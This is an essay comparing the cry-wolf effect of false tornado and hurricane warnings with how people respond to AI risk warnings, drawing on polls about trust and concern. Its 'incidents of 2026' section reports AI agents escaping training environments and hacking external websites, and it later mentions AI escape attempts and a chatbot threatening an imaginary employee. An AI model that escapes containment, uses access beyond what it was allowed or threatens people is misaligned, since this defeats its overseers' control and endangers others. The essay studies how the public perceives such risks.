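A 10% chance of disaster can still be worth acting on. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that would reliably prevent the disaster is worthwhile if it costs less than a tenth of the loss. The rule is harder to apply to AI than to a household deciding whether to go to the basement, because people disagree about the cost, the loss, the probability and whether the precaution would work.

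### Impressions and trust

Residents' beliefs about false tornado warnings barely tracked the official FAR, so people probably won't track the accuracy of AI warnings any better, since those have no official record. They are more likely to react to their general impression of how accurate the warnings have been and to how much they trust whoever gives them.

That impression may include claims that were not warnings about AI. Jones lists Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's promises about the metaverse and Elon Musk's forecast of a person on Mars. Joplin residents similarly complained of constant sirens, although the city had rarely sounded them except in tests. If people judge AI warnings partly by the tech industry's failed predictions and promises, careful researchers can lose credibility through no fault of their own.

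Trust also works differently when the source of the warning is building the thing it warns about. Most US adults trust the National Weather Service. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Yet 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) were both distrustful and concerned.

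In the tornado surveys, people who trusted forecasters less were less willing to act. With AI, distrust may have the opposite effect because AI companies, unlike forecasters, build the thing that may be dangerous. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless has more reason to worry about their systems, whether or not they believe the companies' own statements.

### Who has to act

When a family goes to the basement after a tornado warning, the same people bear the inconvenience and get the protection. Responses to AI warnings include voting, regulation and decisions inside companies, and one voter has almost no effect on the outcome. People could believe an AI warning completely and still do nothing because there is little they can do alone, so a lack of public action would be poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

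Many poll respondents support action in principle. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 47% thought companies should slow down, and 30% thought companies should stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way. Support for AI regulation could shrink once it affected people's jobs or bills, much as people seem to shelter from tornadoes less often than they plan to.

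A few hundred officials and executives may be a more important audience for AI warnings than the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed talk of AI risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and that White House adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". An OpenAI spokesperson, meanwhile, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. None of the weather studies measured how false alarms affect people in such positions, who have their own experts, rivals and political interests.

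The closest parallel is in Joplin, where officials hesitated to sound the sirens a second time. People worried about AI could make the same mistake if they hold back a well-founded warning for fear of sounding alarmist. Tornado forecasters know roughly how many more tornadoes they would miss by raising fewer false alarms, but nobody can make the equivalent estimate for AI.

### Public concern has mostly risen

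Polls mostly don't show the fall in concern about AI that one might expect if repeated warnings had worn the public out. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. Two of the surveys have asked the same question at different times, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a third such series.

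| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited, compared with the reverse | About 2 to 1 (2021) | 52% to 9% (June 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

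In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. It later changed the wording, which may account for part of that rise. The Pew and Quinnipiac questions also cover AI in general, so people may be thinking of jobs or schoolwork. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view in an AP-NORC poll in late September 2026, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found growing worry.

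The rise in concern doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. The effect is the difference between how people respond now and how they would have responded without the earlier false alarms, and polls show only the first. AI systems became far more capable between 2021 and 2026. Suppose this alone would have raised concern by 30 points, and failed warnings lowered it by 10. Polls would show a 20-point rise, and the warnings would seem to have done no damage. The hurricane studies had the same difficulty, because some storms were more dangerous than others.

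Steady concern doesn't prove a cry-wolf effect either. Concern among conservatives surveyed by YouGov barely changed in three years, while concern among liberals rose by 19 points. False alarms could have cancelled out the effect of more capable AI on conservatives, but liberals lived through the same warnings, so politics seems a better explanation for the difference. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Politics seems to have affected hurricane evacuations similarly.

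### The incidents of 2026

People who had heard warnings that AI systems might slip out of their developers' control may see recent incidents as confirmation. ABC News reports that in recent months AI agents from leading companies have escaped the closed environments used for their training, hacked into external websites, and interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. These incidents involved real websites rather than fictional companies.

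Not everyone will see AI incidents as confirming the warnings. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, treats stories of rogue agents as publicity that impresses investors. Other people might blame careless engineers rather than misaligned machines, or point out that nobody died. Weather has some of this ambiguity too, but an agency decides whether a tornado occurred. No equivalent body decides whether an AI incident confirmed a warning, so the same event can raise one person's trust in the warnings and lower another's.

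Some people also worry that minor incidents, even real ones, will dull the public's reactions. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes researchers who have seen so many weak, harmless examples that they are "inoculated against concern". A companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, predicts that slightly more competent AI escape attempts will be "an old story" by the time one succeeds.

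People can get used to alarms even when they are true, which is a different mechanism from the cry-wolf effect. Research on hurricane near misses suggests that a near miss could make people more or less cautious, depending partly on whether they came home to visible damage, such as a fallen tree. An AI agent that breaks into a real company's systems seems more like a near miss with damage, and a chatbot that threatens an imaginary employee seems more like one without. But this comparison is a guess, and researchers who see such cases every week may react differently from people who read about one or two a year.

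### How someone could measure the effect

An experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read about past AI warnings that came to nothing and others to read unrelated news, then show everyone the same new warning. Besides asking how concerned people are, they could give them a choice that costs money, such as whether to donate part of their survey payment to safety research. They would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the size of the effect in the seasonal-forecast experiment.

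An experiment in which people read about five failed warnings in ten minutes would share a weakness with the laboratory studies of alarms, because reading about the warnings isn't the same as living through them over five years. A panel study would be slower but more convincing. Researchers could record now which AI warnings people have heard, whom they trust and what they have done in response, then interview the same people after a warning with a clear deadline expires. They would also need to record each person's politics and what else had happened in AI by then. If they used Coxon's date, the second interviews would be in about 2030.
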